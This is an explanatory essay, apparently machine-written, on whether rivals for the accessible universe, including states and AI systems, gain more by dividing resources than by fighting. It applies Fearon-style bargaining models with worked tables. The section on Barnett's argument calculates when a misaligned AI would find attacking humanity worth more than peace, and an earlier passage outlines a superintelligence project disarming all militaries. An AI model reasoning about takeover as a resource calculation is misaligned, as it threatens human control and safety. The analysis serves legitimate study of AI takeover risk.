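# Lopsided odds and the gains from dividing the universe instead of fighting for it

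## The choice between dividing the universe and fighting over it

Some writers on the long-term future ask what rivals should do when each has a chance of controlling almost everything that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach. The rivals may be states, companies, groups with different ideals, AI systems, or humanity on one side and AI systems on the other. They can agree on a division, or they can fight and let the winner take everything. War is wasteful, so some division ought to leave both sides better off than fighting would, and several writers defend cooperation for that reason. The argument is easiest to follow when the rivals have equal chances, and harder to assess when one of them is almost sure to win, when a surprise attack would improve the attacker's odds, or when the war would destroy very little.

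### The resources at stake

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent from Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. The sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The accessible universe is all the matter and energy in that sphere.

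Twenty billion galaxies is an upper limit, because spacecraft travel more slowly than light and the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth as much matter. The estimate also depends on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Ord notes that the limits would need a new analysis if this model turns out to be badly wrong.

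For rivals considering a deal, the rate of loss matters as well as the total. About three galaxies become unreachable each year, roughly one part in five billion. Ord is concerned with when to launch spacecraft, but the figure applies equally to negotiation, where ten years of talks would put some thirty galaxies out of reach. Any danger from delay would come from a change in the balance of power during the talks.

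### How one rival could become almost sure to win

In most wars between great powers, neither side can count on total victory. The case for expecting a fight over the universe to be different rests on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, defines this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely.

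The usual route to such a lead runs through AI. Patell and Guest describe how a small initial lead in AI development might compound into a much larger one. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an openly speculative account from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate 99% of the economy or more, raise an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and then seize the resources of space and keep others away from them. There may be a slower, economic route too. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, explores how the leading AI country could come to control more than 99% of world output through growth that itself keeps accelerating. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can stand in for human workers across a wide range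 of the economy.)

Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. But if it is, one rival's chance of winning could rise close to certainty before any fighting began. The "chance of victory" could then mean either the chance of winning a war fought now or the current chance of gaining the decisive advantage later.

### Fearon's argument and its extension to the future

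The comparison between dividing and fighting comes from the study of ordinary wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why wars recur even though both sides know beforehand that they are costly. If two states could foresee how a war would end, they could adopt that outcome without fighting and keep what the war would have destroyed. Because neither can foresee it, Fearon treats war as a lottery that is costly to enter. State A wins everything, valued at 1, with probability p, so war is worth p minus A's costs to A, and 1 − p minus B's costs to B. Both sides prefer any division that gives each of them more than war is worth to them. In his example, two people are splitting $100, and each can instead pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

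The result depends on three assumptions. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. The sides must not enjoy gambling, meaning they like a guaranteed half at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The thing in dispute must also be finely divisible enough. Galaxies meet this last condition unusually well because there are billions of them and a border can run between any two, but a rival's goal of abolishing some practice everywhere is harder to divide.

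Since a deal better for both sides exists under these conditions, Fearon holds that an explanation of war has to show what stops them from reaching it. His two main answers are that states have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misrepresent it, and that they face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. He accepts indivisible stakes as a logical possibility but finds that explanation less convincing.

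Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, applied the argument to the universe in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). In his example, two ideologies race to control the first AGI, and the winner takes over the future light cone, the region of space and time that actions taken now can still affect. One side wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means losing most wild habitats. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so if total victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat is worth 0, the race is worth an expected 50. Tomasik supposes that a compromise that spares the animals the ecologists care about most and removes many of the rest might be worth about 60 to each side. He cites Fearon for the view that the terms of such a settlement should roughly match each side's chance of winning.

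Tomasik's 10 extra points exist because the two sides care most about different things and each can give up what it values least, not because a deal avoids destruction. Fearon's gains come from avoiding the costs and risk of war. Others have since applied Fearon's reasoning to different pairs of rivals. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, for example, applies it to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power.

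### The model

With a small change, Fearon's set-up can describe a contest over all the resources of the accessible universe. Let those resources total 1, and call the side more likely to win a war the leader. If the two sides fight, the leader wins with probability p and the weaker side wins with probability 1 − p. War destroys a fraction d of all resources, so the winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing. A deal destroys nothing. The weaker side gets an agreed share and the leader keeps the rest.

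In this version, the waste from fighting comes out of the prize, whereas in Fearon's each side bears its own losses whether it wins or not. Taking the waste out of the prize seems the better description when the loser is left with nothing.

Economists compare a gamble with a guaranteed share by using the certainty equivalent, which here is the guaranteed share that a side finds exactly as good as the gamble of war. A side prefers a deal to war if the deal gives it more than this. L is the leader's certainty equivalent and W is the weaker side's.

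- The surplus is what remains of the whole after each side has received its certainty equivalent, 1 − L − W. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) measures the gains from a deal between great powers in the same way.
- The largest acceptable concession is the biggest share that the leader would give up and still prefer the deal to war. It equals 1 − L, or strictly speaking anything just short of it, since at 1 − L the leader is indifferent.

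A deal is possible when the surplus is above zero, that is, when the largest acceptable concession is bigger than W, the least the weaker side would settle for.

### How much good more resources do

None of these quantities can be calculated without knowing how much a side gains from having more. Two sides facing the same odds and the same destruction can still value the gamble very differently.

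If a side has resource-linear values, twice the resources are exactly twice as good to it. The standard example is a being that wants as many paperclips as possible, and Tomasik points out that a being that wants as much happiness as possible also has such values. A side with these values is risk-neutral, meaning it finds a guaranteed half of the universe exactly as good as a 50% chance of all of it.

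Forethought describes people with logarithmic values as caring about the order of magnitude of the resources they control. Each tenfold increase adds the same amount of good, so going from ten galaxies to a hundred is worth as much as going from a billion to ten billion. Taken literally, logarithmic values make ending up with nothing infinitely bad, so a calculation that uses them has to assume the loser keeps something. In Forethought's example, the winner holds 10,000 units and the loser 1.

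Resource-satiable values are fully met by a limited amount of resources. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, perhaps with a few backups. Twenty billion galaxies would serve her no better than a small part of one, so she cares about the probability of getting that part.

Tomasik imagines a type of agent that Fearon's assumptions exclude, one who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then yield only a quarter of the possible value, so the agent would rather take a 50% chance of getting everything than a guaranteed half. He thinks agents like this are rare.

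### Even odds, and a war that destroys a tenth

Suppose both rivals have resource-linear values and equal chances of winning a war (p = 0.5), and that the war would destroy a tenth of the universe (d = 0.1). The winner would hold the remaining 0.9. Since each side's values are linear, its gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the universe. The two certainty equivalents add up to 0.9, so dividing the universe without fighting leaves a surplus of 0.1.

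Each side would need 9 billion of the 20 billion galaxies to prefer peace, which leaves 2 billion to share. Either side would concede up to 0.55 of the whole. An even split would give each side 10 billion, a billion more than it could expect from fighting.

The tenth left over is the tenth that war would have destroyed. Rivals who value resources linearly do not mind risk itself, so in this model a deal benefits them only by avoiding that destruction. If d were zero, there would be no surplus. Tomasik makes the corresponding point that a rival that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples would both be indifferent between a guaranteed share of the universe and a gamble for all of it, if the chance of winning equaled the share.

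Any share from 0.45 to 0.55 is a possible bargain, and the model does not determine which one the two sides reach. To choose one, Tomasik uses the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here it gives each side half.

A destruction fraction of 0.1 is convenient for arithmetic but very large. A war that ruined the entire Milky Way and nothing else would destroy about one part in 20 billion. By Ord's figures, a war that only delayed expansion into space would have to delay it by something like half a billion years to put a tenth of the galaxies out of reach. To reach 0.1, the fighting would have to spread far beyond Earth, or the rivals would have to burn up a great deal of the universe preparing for it. Because d counts only resources, the deaths of everyone now alive would barely change it, and a side that cares about those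 deaths has a reason for peace that d does not capture.

The model also treats all resources as interchangeable. Tomasik's paperclip maker needs planets with iron and carbon, while the happiness maximiser needs stars for energy, so the two could gain from trade even if war used up no resources. The model's estimate of the surplus for such a pair is therefore too low.

### Where writers part ways

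The most basic dispute is over how uneven odds affect the surplus from dividing the universe. If the rivals value resources linearly, uneven odds may leave the surplus unchanged, but if they value resources logarithmically, Forethought calculates that it shrinks towards zero as one side approaches certain victory. Which result applies depends on what states, companies or AI systems want from distant galaxies, and nobody has good evidence about that. A surplus also doesn't determine how much of the universe the weaker side gets, because a near-certain winner might agree to a deal and concede almost nothing.

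A deal that benefits both rivals in the model might still not survive in practice. Each rival may do better by attacking than by waiting for the other to attack, and the model leaves out timing. If the leader's victory becomes assured after the deal, it may also have no reason to hand over the weaker side's share. Fearon's states have reputations to protect and other states to deal with later, but Forethought notes that the threat of sanctions or a damaged reputation no longer matters to a power that can secure a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word.

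Goldstein doubts that bargaining models apply once one side is vastly stronger. He leaves such cases out of his analysis, comparing them to people stepping on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power widens. In the terms used above, d may shrink as p grows, and a surplus that consists only of avoided destruction would shrink too. The case for dividing therefore depends heavily on how close to 1 the win probability can get, and on whether both sides would agree on the number. If each side is convinced that it would win, each demands nearly everything, and no division satisfies both.

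## The view that a deal pays whatever the odds

Political scientists who see war as a failure of bargaining hold that the odds of victory decide the terms of a settlement but not whether it is worth making. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this view became standard after Fearon's article. They write that the likely winner has more bargaining power and should get a better deal, but that both sides still do better by negotiating than by fighting. They use Fearon's explanations for why a side that will clearly lose does not give in at the outset, which are hidden information, a commitment problem or an indivisible prize, but not lopsided odds.

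A lottery is the easiest way to see why a deal pays whatever the odds. Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9. The two sides could instead draw lots, with nine tickets for the leader and one for the weaker side, and let the winner take everything. Each side would keep the same chance of winning, and they would avoid the destruction of a war. This works at any odds, even for a prize that nobody can divide. Fearon mentions that Mafia dons have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. The loser has to accept the result, but that commitment problem would arise at even odds too.

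Rivals whose values are linear in resources don't need a lottery, because they value a guaranteed fraction p of the universe as much as a probability p of getting all of it. Tomasik suggests treating two such rivals as if each already owned a miniature universe, one p times the size of the whole and the other 1 − p times.

### The calculation for two resource-linear rivals

The lottery argument has an exact counterpart in the model. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyses two states bargaining over territory when a war would destroy a fraction d of its value. The leader's gamble is worth p(1 − d) and the weaker side's is worth (1 − p)(1 − d). With linear values these are also the certainty equivalents, and together they come to

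p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d) = 1 − d.

The win probability cancels out. The surplus is d whether the odds are even or a thousand to one.

Goldstein works two examples with the same payoffs, both for a war that destroys a fifth of the prize. A side with an even chance finds war worth 0.4 of the whole, and a side with a 70% chance finds it worth 0.56. The opponent's gamble is worth 0.4 in the even contest and 0.24 in the uneven one, so the two gambles add up to 0.8 both times and a deal saves 0.2. (Goldstein gives the range of possible bargains as running from p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d). The upper end should be 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), because one side can take everything except the least that the other would accept.)

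The leader's largest acceptable concession is therefore

1 − p(1 − d) = (1 − p) + pd.

The term 1 − p is the share the leader would expect to lose through defeat, and pd is the damage it would expect to suffer in winning. As p approaches 1, the risk of defeat disappears and the concession approaches d, so a leader sure to win would give up at most what the war would destroy.

The table applies these formulas to four cases, with every figure a percentage of the accessible universe.

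| Win probability (p) | Destruction fraction (d) | Least the weaker side accepts | Largest concession by the leader | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 19% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 1.99% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0999% | 0.1999% | 0.1% |

The odds go from even in the top row to nine to one in the second. The weaker side would then accept as little as 9%, down from 45%, and the leader would concede at most 19%, down from 55%. Both limits fall by 36 points, so the surplus stays at 10%.

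The surplus is smaller in the bottom rows only because d is smaller there. If the war would still destroy a tenth of everything, a leader with a 99.9% chance of victory would concede just over 10% to a rival with one chance in a thousand. The concession looks far too generous because almost all of it is to avoid the damage, not to reflect the rival's chance of winning.

In the last row, where d is a thousandth, the leader would give up at most 0.2%. The weaker side would need about 20 million of 20 billion galaxies and could get at most about 40 million.

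### Odds and the risk of war

The idea that a deal can be better than fighting whatever the odds is older than Fearon's model. Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, argued that a war continues unless both sides believe a settlement would make them better off, and that raising one side's chance of winning may not make a settlement more likely. The table suggests that this is because better odds lead the stronger side to ask for more and the weaker side to settle for less, and the two changes offset each other.

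Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2016) credit Wittman with conjecturing, and Fearon with proving, that the probability of victory has no effect on the likelihood of war in the commonly used model where one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. They call this almost conventional wisdom. They also find reasonable cases in which a move towards a balance of power makes war less likely, even when the side making the offer becomes more aggressive in its demands. The lack of effect is therefore a property of particular bargaining models, and changing how the sides bargain can remove it.

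### When each side bears its own costs

Fearon's original version, in which each side bears a fixed cost of fighting whether it wins or loses, gives a harsher result at lopsided odds. If the leader's cost is cA and the weaker side's is cB, both as fractions of the prize, war is worth p − cA to the leader and 1 − p − cB to the weaker side. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the leader a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon cuts this range off at 0 and 1, since a share can't be negative or exceed the whole prize.

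The cut-off at 1 matters when p is high. Suppose p = 0.99 and war costs the leader 0.005 and the weaker side 0.05. The leader would accept any share above 0.985. The formula puts the top of the range at 1.04, so the range stops at 1. War is worth 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04 to the weaker side, so it would rather give up the whole universe than fight. The same is true whenever cB is larger than 1 − p. Both sides still prefer some agreement to war, as the theory predicts, but that agreement may leave the weaker side with no share of the universe.

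This cannot happen when the waste comes out of the prize. The loser of a war then ends up with nothing, just like a side that surrenders everything, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of victory is worth something and the weaker side will always hold out for a share. Fixed costs make defeat worse than surrender, because people die or the loser forfeits things that the victor would otherwise have left alone.

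Which version fits depends on who the weaker side is. Humans who expected to survive a surrender would have a lot to lose by fighting. A machine that wanted only paperclips, and would get none if it surrendered, would lose nothing more if it fought and was defeated. At the same odds, the humans might give in while the machine might hold out for its fraction of a percent. Weaker animals often give in, as the humans might. Tomasik notes that animals scare off rivals by showing their size, and he suggests that the fights people see may be the cases where this fails.

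In an appendix, Fearon analyses a game in which the leader does not know the weaker side's cost of fighting and makes a single demand. The weaker side fights if the demand exceeds the leader's win probability by more than that cost. Suppose the leader's own cost is 1% of the prize, and the leader thinks the weaker side's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. (These illustrative numbers are not Fearon's.) The leader's best demands are then as follows.

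- At p = 0.5 it demands 54.5%, and the chance of war is 45%.
- At p = 0.9 it demands 94.5%, and the chance of war is still 45%.
- At p = 0.99 it demands everything, and the chance of war falls to 10%.
- At p = 0.999 it also demands everything, and the chance of war is 1%.

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader demands more and the risk of war stays the same, as the conventional wisdom holds. Beyond 0.9 the leader already demands everything, and war becomes less likely as p rises, because a weaker side with almost no chance of winning will fight only if its costs are close to zero. So in this game extreme odds make peace more likely, and the leader gets everything.

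### Compromise weighted by power

Tomasik ties the terms of a compromise to each side's chance of winning, including any chance it has of growing stronger. He compares a small movement with good prospects to a start-up whose founders must decide whether to sell now or wait for a better price. He adds that compromise is "necessarily weighted by power", and that this seems unavoidable even for people who think every individual deserves an equal say.

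Tomasik's example of a hopeless side is Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. The opponents of slavery are so much stronger that a compromise between them and Joe would come out more than 99% against slavery. They could instead offer him a couple of extra shirts for letting them persuade him. Joe gets very little, but Tomasik thinks there might still be a trade that both sides would want.

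The gain in such trades comes from differences in what people care about, and here the odds do affect its size. Tomasik returns to his race between the ecologists and the animal welfarists, who oppose wild-animal suffering, this time giving the ecologists an 80% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 80 points to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. The Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 and 34, so the ecologists gain about 8 points and the welfarists about 14.

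If the ecologists' chance were 99% and the possible trade-offs stayed the same, the Nash solution would give them about 99.6 and the welfarists about 6. These figures extend Tomasik's calculation and are not his own. The welfarists would get about six times what they would expect from fighting, but the ecologists would gain only about 0.6 of a point. The odds cancel out exactly only when both sides want the same interchangeable resources and value them linearly. Logarithmic values also break the result because they shrink the surplus.

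### Barnett's case that a misaligned AI would settle

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, has applied the argument to an AI whose goals conflict with human goals. His exchange with Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper. Barnett thinks an AI that could take over the world would not necessarily want to. It would have to compare a takeover with what it could get by working within a system of trade, compromise and law, where it might become very rich. War uses up resources, and unless victory is certain, the AI risks losing everything, which matters if it is at all risk-averse.

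Barnett also thinks that if humans are easy to beat, they are not much of a threat, so an AI gains little by beating them. He expects AI systems to inherit many existing laws and institutions, under which people could keep substantial property. War could still happen, he says, if some party were irrational, unwilling to compromise or mistaken about its chances of winning.

The concession formula can be used to check the claim that an AI would gain little by beating a weak humanity. A resource-linear AI prefers peace only if the share that humans keep is no larger than (1 − p) + pd. With p = 0.999 and d = 0.001, the limit is about 0.2% of all resources. Such an AI would prefer peace if humans kept 0.1%, but it would prefer war if they had a legal claim to 5%, because war would give it an expected 99.8% and peace only 95%. Peace would then be the better choice only if war destroyed at least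 about 5% of all resources.

So what an AI gains by attacking depends on how much humans own, and human weakness doesn't reduce that gain. If people kept the Earth and a few nearby stars, Barnett's point would easily hold, because these are a negligible part of 20 billion galaxies. If they kept property rights over a large part of space, it might fail, particularly if, as critics reply, humans could do almost no harm to an AI that attacked them.

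### Who gets the surplus

The size of the surplus doesn't determine who gets it. Powell lets one side make the offer, and that side offers its opponent exactly what war is worth to the opponent. The opponent accepts but is no better off than if it had fought, so the side that made the offer gets everything saved by avoiding war.

In the last row of the table, a leader with this power would give the weaker side about 20 million galaxies and keep the whole surplus. If the weaker side could make the offer, it would get about 40 million. Splitting the surplus equally would give it 30 million, 50% more than its gamble was worth, but would improve the leader's position by only about 0.05%. The weaker side therefore has a strong interest in reaching an agreement, while the leader has very little.

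Another implication, Powell argues, is that if fighting is costly and both sides know all the facts, a satisfied state should always prefer to appease a dissatisfied one, however much it has to concede. He thinks the lead-up to the Second World War shows what is wrong with this. By 1939 the British government was increasingly sure what kind of opponent it faced, and this made it less willing to settle. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not see any way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Powell thinks wars of this kind happen because states cannot commit themselves to an agreement.

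### A surplus that is close to zero

If war would destroy almost nothing, a deal still produces a gain, but a tiny one. If a war on Earth delayed the winner's expansion into space by fifty years, then at Ord's rate of about three galaxies a year, 150 of the 20 billion accessible galaxies would be put out of reach. So d would be less than one part in a hundred million, and the surplus would be only those 150 galaxies. Fearon's version has the same weakness. He measures the costs of war against the value of the prize, and the costs of even a terrible war on Earth could be very small relative to the accessible universe. Wittman reaches a related conclusion about wars already under way, that a reduction in hostilities may make a settlement less likely and so prolong the war.

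With a surplus this small, a deal is worthwhile only if the transaction costs of making and keeping it are smaller still. Lake and Wan compare the bargaining theory of war to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining, which include perfect information and zero transaction costs. Rivals dividing galaxies would face transaction costs. Tomasik points out that they would struggle to verify compliance across intergalactic distances, because whoever controlled a distant galaxy could destroy the inspectors. He thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out probes. The factions could take separate regions, or they could agree on a common payload to send everywhere, which would stop any of them from colonising more than its share.

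Peace may also require both sides to stay armed, which the model leaves out by assuming that a deal destroys nothing. Powell notes that many models of war omit the resources needed to maintain military forces. When he includes them, states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. In the model used here, if armed peace consumed a fraction m of all resources, the surplus would be d − m. With the fifty-year delay, using a thousandth of one percent of the universe for defence would consume more than a thousand times as much as the war would destroy. Two rivals in that position would both prefer to fight, whatever the odds, unless they could find a way to disarm.

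## The view that the gains shrink as one side pulls ahead

A deal can benefit both sides even when war would destroy nothing. A rival that dislikes risk would give up part of its expected winnings to avoid the chance of ending with almost nothing. Two such rivals can insure each other by agreeing on a division before either knows who would win. This gain does depend on the odds, because a side that is almost sure to win has little to insure against.

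Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would generally benefit from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains from superintelligence. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive or who will build it, and each extra unit of wealth is worth less to most people than the last. They think the same is plausibly true of power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Forethought turns this reasoning into a model of two great powers in its paper on post-AGI agreements.

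### The logarithmic model

The US and China each start with 10 units of resources. Without a deal, exactly one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. War destroys no resources, and the units are arbitrary. Both powers value r units at log₁₀(r), so 10,000 units are worth 4 to them and 1 unit is worth 0.

A leader with win probability p therefore has an expected value of p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p. The guaranteed holding worth exactly 4p is 10^(4p) units, and this is the leader's certainty equivalent. The weaker side wins with probability 1 − p, so its certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − p)). The surplus is

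10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each power's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. The gamble would give each power about 5,000 units on average, yet either would trade it for any guarantee above 100. Just over 200 units is therefore enough to satisfy both, which leaves about 9,800 to bargain over. Neither would agree to freeze the present holdings, because each prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 10 units.

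The surplus figures below are Forethought's, and the other columns follow from the formulas. All are percentages of the 10,000 units.

| Win probability (p) | Least the leader accepts | Least the weaker side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.90 | 39.8% | 0.025% | 60.2% |
| 0.95 | 63.1% | 0.016% | 36.9% |
| 0.99 | 91.2% | 0.011% | 8.8% |

The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead, whereas it stayed constant for resource-linear rivals. The weaker side would accept 1% of the universe even if the odds were equal, so its minimum share can barely fall as its odds worsen, while the leader's minimum rises towards the whole.

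The gains shrink mostly once the odds are very lopsided. At nine to one the surplus is still 60.2%, and the leader would give up about that much to avoid a one-in-ten chance of defeat. The leader prefers an even split to the gamble as long as 10^(4p) is at most 5,000, or p is at most about 0.92. By symmetry, the other power prefers it as long as p is at least about 0.08. Outside that range, any deal both prefer must favour the leader.

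Forethought states that some deal exists at any odds short of certainty. But its formula gives a slightly negative surplus above a win probability of about 0.99999, because the deal divides 10,000 units while the winner and loser of a war hold 10,001 between them. The claim holds if the deal divides all 10,001 units.

### How much depends on the assumed stakes

The figures of 10,000 and 1 are only illustrations, but the results are sensitive to them. Call R the number of times more that the winner holds than the loser. The leader's largest acceptable concession, as a share of what the winner would hold, is then

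1 − 1/R^(1 − p).

Forethought's R is 10⁴, but R could be far higher for a contest over the accessible universe. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, and Ord's range is a thousand times higher. R would be 10²⁰ if the winner took 10²⁰ stars and the loser kept one, and roughly 10¹⁰ if the loser kept one galaxy out of 20 billion. The next table shows the leader's largest concession under each assumption, calculated from the formula rather than taken from a source.

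| Win probability (p) | R = 10⁴ | R = 10¹⁰ | R = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60.2% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.95 | 36.9% | 68.4% | 90.0% |
| 0.99 | 8.8% | 20.6% | 36.9% |
| 0.999 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

At p = 0.99, raising the stakes R from 10⁴ to 10²⁰ increases the concession from about 9% to about 37%. Multiplying the leader's chance of defeat by five would have the same effect. At the higher stakes, an even split stays acceptable to the leader until p passes about 0.985.

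For a leader close to certain victory, the concession is roughly its chance of losing multiplied by the natural logarithm of R, which is about 9 when R is 10⁴ and about 46 when R is 10²⁰. For a resource-linear leader, the multiplier would be 1.

The size of the concession depends as much on what the loser keeps as on what the winner gains. In Forethought's example, a defeated power drops to a tenth of its present holdings. If it kept all 10 of its units instead, the concession at p = 0.99 would fall to 6.7%. If it kept almost nothing, even a leader with a one-in-a-million chance of losing would hand over nearly everything to avoid the risk. It is hard to believe that any state values outcomes this way, so logarithmic values are probably a poor description of preferences near total loss.

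The surplus also shrinks as one side pulls ahead if the value of resources is their square root rather than their logarithm. Forethought uses square-root values in a simpler risk-sharing example. Applying them to the contest between the powers, and letting the loser keep nothing, gives a surplus of 2p(1 − p). This is 50% at even odds, 18% at p = 0.9 and 2% at p = 0.99. The surplus shrinks much sooner than with logarithmic values, and raising the stakes no longer helps.

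### When war also destroys resources

Forethought's model assumes that war destroys nothing, which isolates the effect of risk. If war instead destroys a fraction d, the winner ends up with 10,000 × (1 − d) units and the loser still keeps 1. The leader's certainty equivalent becomes [10,000 × (1 − d)]^p. As p approaches 1, the leader's certainty equivalent approaches 10,000 × (1 − d), the weaker side's approaches 1, and the surplus approaches d.

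With d = 0.1, the surplus for rivals with logarithmic values is 63.8% at p = 0.9, 17.8% at p = 0.99 and 10.8% at p = 0.999. Without destruction, it would be 8.8% at p = 0.99 and 0.9% at p = 0.999. So as p approaches 1, their surplus falls towards d, which is the surplus that resource-linear rivals have at every p.

### Why the expected surplus falls with time

If the surplus is largest near even odds, rivals who start there should make a deal at once. The right choice is less obvious when one side already has, say, an 80% chance of winning, because the odds might swing back towards even and the surplus would then grow. Forethought argues that waiting still reduces the surplus on average, whatever the starting odds.

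The argument assumes that both powers share one estimate of p and revise it rationally as news arrives. Today's estimate must then equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, because if both powers expected it to rise, they would already have raised it. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

The surplus is also a concave function of p, so its graph curves like an arch. Its second derivative is −16(ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))], which is negative at every p. A step towards certainty therefore always lowers the surplus by more than an equal step towards even odds raises it, and the average surplus after the news is never higher than the surplus now.

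Suppose p is 0.9 today and next year's news will move it to 0.99 or 0.81 with equal probability (these numbers are not Forethought's). The surplus would be 8.8% in the first case and 82.6% in the second, an average of 45.7%, compared with 60.2% today.

Forethought also gives impartial reasons for making a deal early. Closer odds make more equal divisions possible, and a future with at least two centres of power would let people compare systems, move between them, and trade across different moral outlooks.

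### Who gains from waiting, and how the weaker side can pay

Forethought finds that if the two powers will split any surplus by a fixed rule, such as half each, the leader gains by holding out and the weaker side wants to settle. One might instead expect the leader to want to lock in its lead and the weaker side to want to delay.

The reason is what each side can fall back on. In the example above, the leader's certainty equivalent is 39.8% today and averages 54.3% after the news. The weaker side's also rises on average, but by less than one unit in 10,000, while its half of the surplus shrinks.

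Settling today with an equal split of the surplus would give the leader 69.9% and the weaker side 30.1%. If they waited, the leader would get either 95.6% or 58.7%, leaving the weaker side 4.4% or 41.3%. With logarithmic values, waiting is worth as much as a guaranteed 13.5% to the weaker side and a guaranteed 74.9% to the leader, so the leader would turn down 69.9% today and wait.

Waiting would be worth 74.9% to the stronger side and 13.5% to the weaker side, which adds up to only 88.4%. If the weaker side offered 80% today and kept 20%, both would do better than by waiting. Forethought describes this as a side payment out of the surplus that delay would destroy, and concludes that both sides should prefer to make a deal early.

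A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. The rivals could agree now on the average of the divisions they would reach after the news, which here is 77.1% to 22.9%. Each side would expect the same amount of resources as if it had waited, but without the risk. This works for any two risk-averse rivals who assign the same probabilities to the possible news, however they split the surplus.

### Reasons why rivals might not settle early

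Willingness to settle depends on the two powers sharing an estimate of the odds. If each is convinced that news will favour it, each will expect to bargain from a stronger position next year. Logarithmic values make a deal fairly robust to overconfidence. Even if each side thought it had a 90% chance of winning, each would accept 39.8% of the universe, so a division could still satisfy both. By contrast, two rivals who valued resources linearly and expected a war to destroy a tenth of the universe could not agree if each put its own chance of winning above about 56%.

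Bargaining can cause delay. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first choose among many possible agreements and then enforce the one they choose. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, because each can punish cheating later. But they will also live with its terms for longer, which gives each a reason to hold out for a better deal. Fearon thinks this may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than theories based only on enforcement.

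A permanent division of the accessible universe would be an extreme case. At even odds in Forethought's model, both sides prefer any split from 1% to 99% to the gamble of fighting, so each could hold out for a much larger share. Logarithmic values reduce the temptation to do so, because moving from an even split to 99% would add only 0.3 to a power's value, while falling to 1% would reduce it by 1.7.

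Economists have studied a similar effect of information on insurance. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk sharing with private and public information*, trace the conventional view to Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that news can make risk-averse people worse off if it arrives before they have insured against it. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, shows that in competitive markets better information makes everyone worse off, provided that total demand is what it would be if one person owned all the wealth. Two great powers are not a competitive market, so this supports the view only by analogy.

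Denderski and Stoltenberg also find an exception that could matter to secretive rivals. In their model, parties insure each other's incomes but can walk away, and each has private information about its own future. A party with bad private news has a reason to pretend the news is good, because it then seems to need the deal less and can ask for better terms. When private information is precise enough, better public information improves risk sharing because it makes this pretence easier to deal with. A state whose AI programme was secretly failing would have the same reason to bluff. Waiting until inspectors could assess both programmes might then be worth some loss of surplus, though the inspections would also change the shared odds.

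Politics may also make an early deal hard to reach. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his view that collaboration should start while nobody knows who will gain most from it. He thinks this is difficult because few people at that point recognise how important the project is.

### The objection from haste

Forethought regards haste as the main objection to its own proposal, because the rivals would be making enormously consequential decisions before they were wise enough to make them. Forethought worries that someone might later see that their reasoning was bad at the time, whatever happened afterwards. For example, they might have traded away resources because they could not imagine using more than they had, and only later thought of the personal or moral purposes those resources could have served. This differs from the harmless regret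 someone may feel after buying insurance they never needed.

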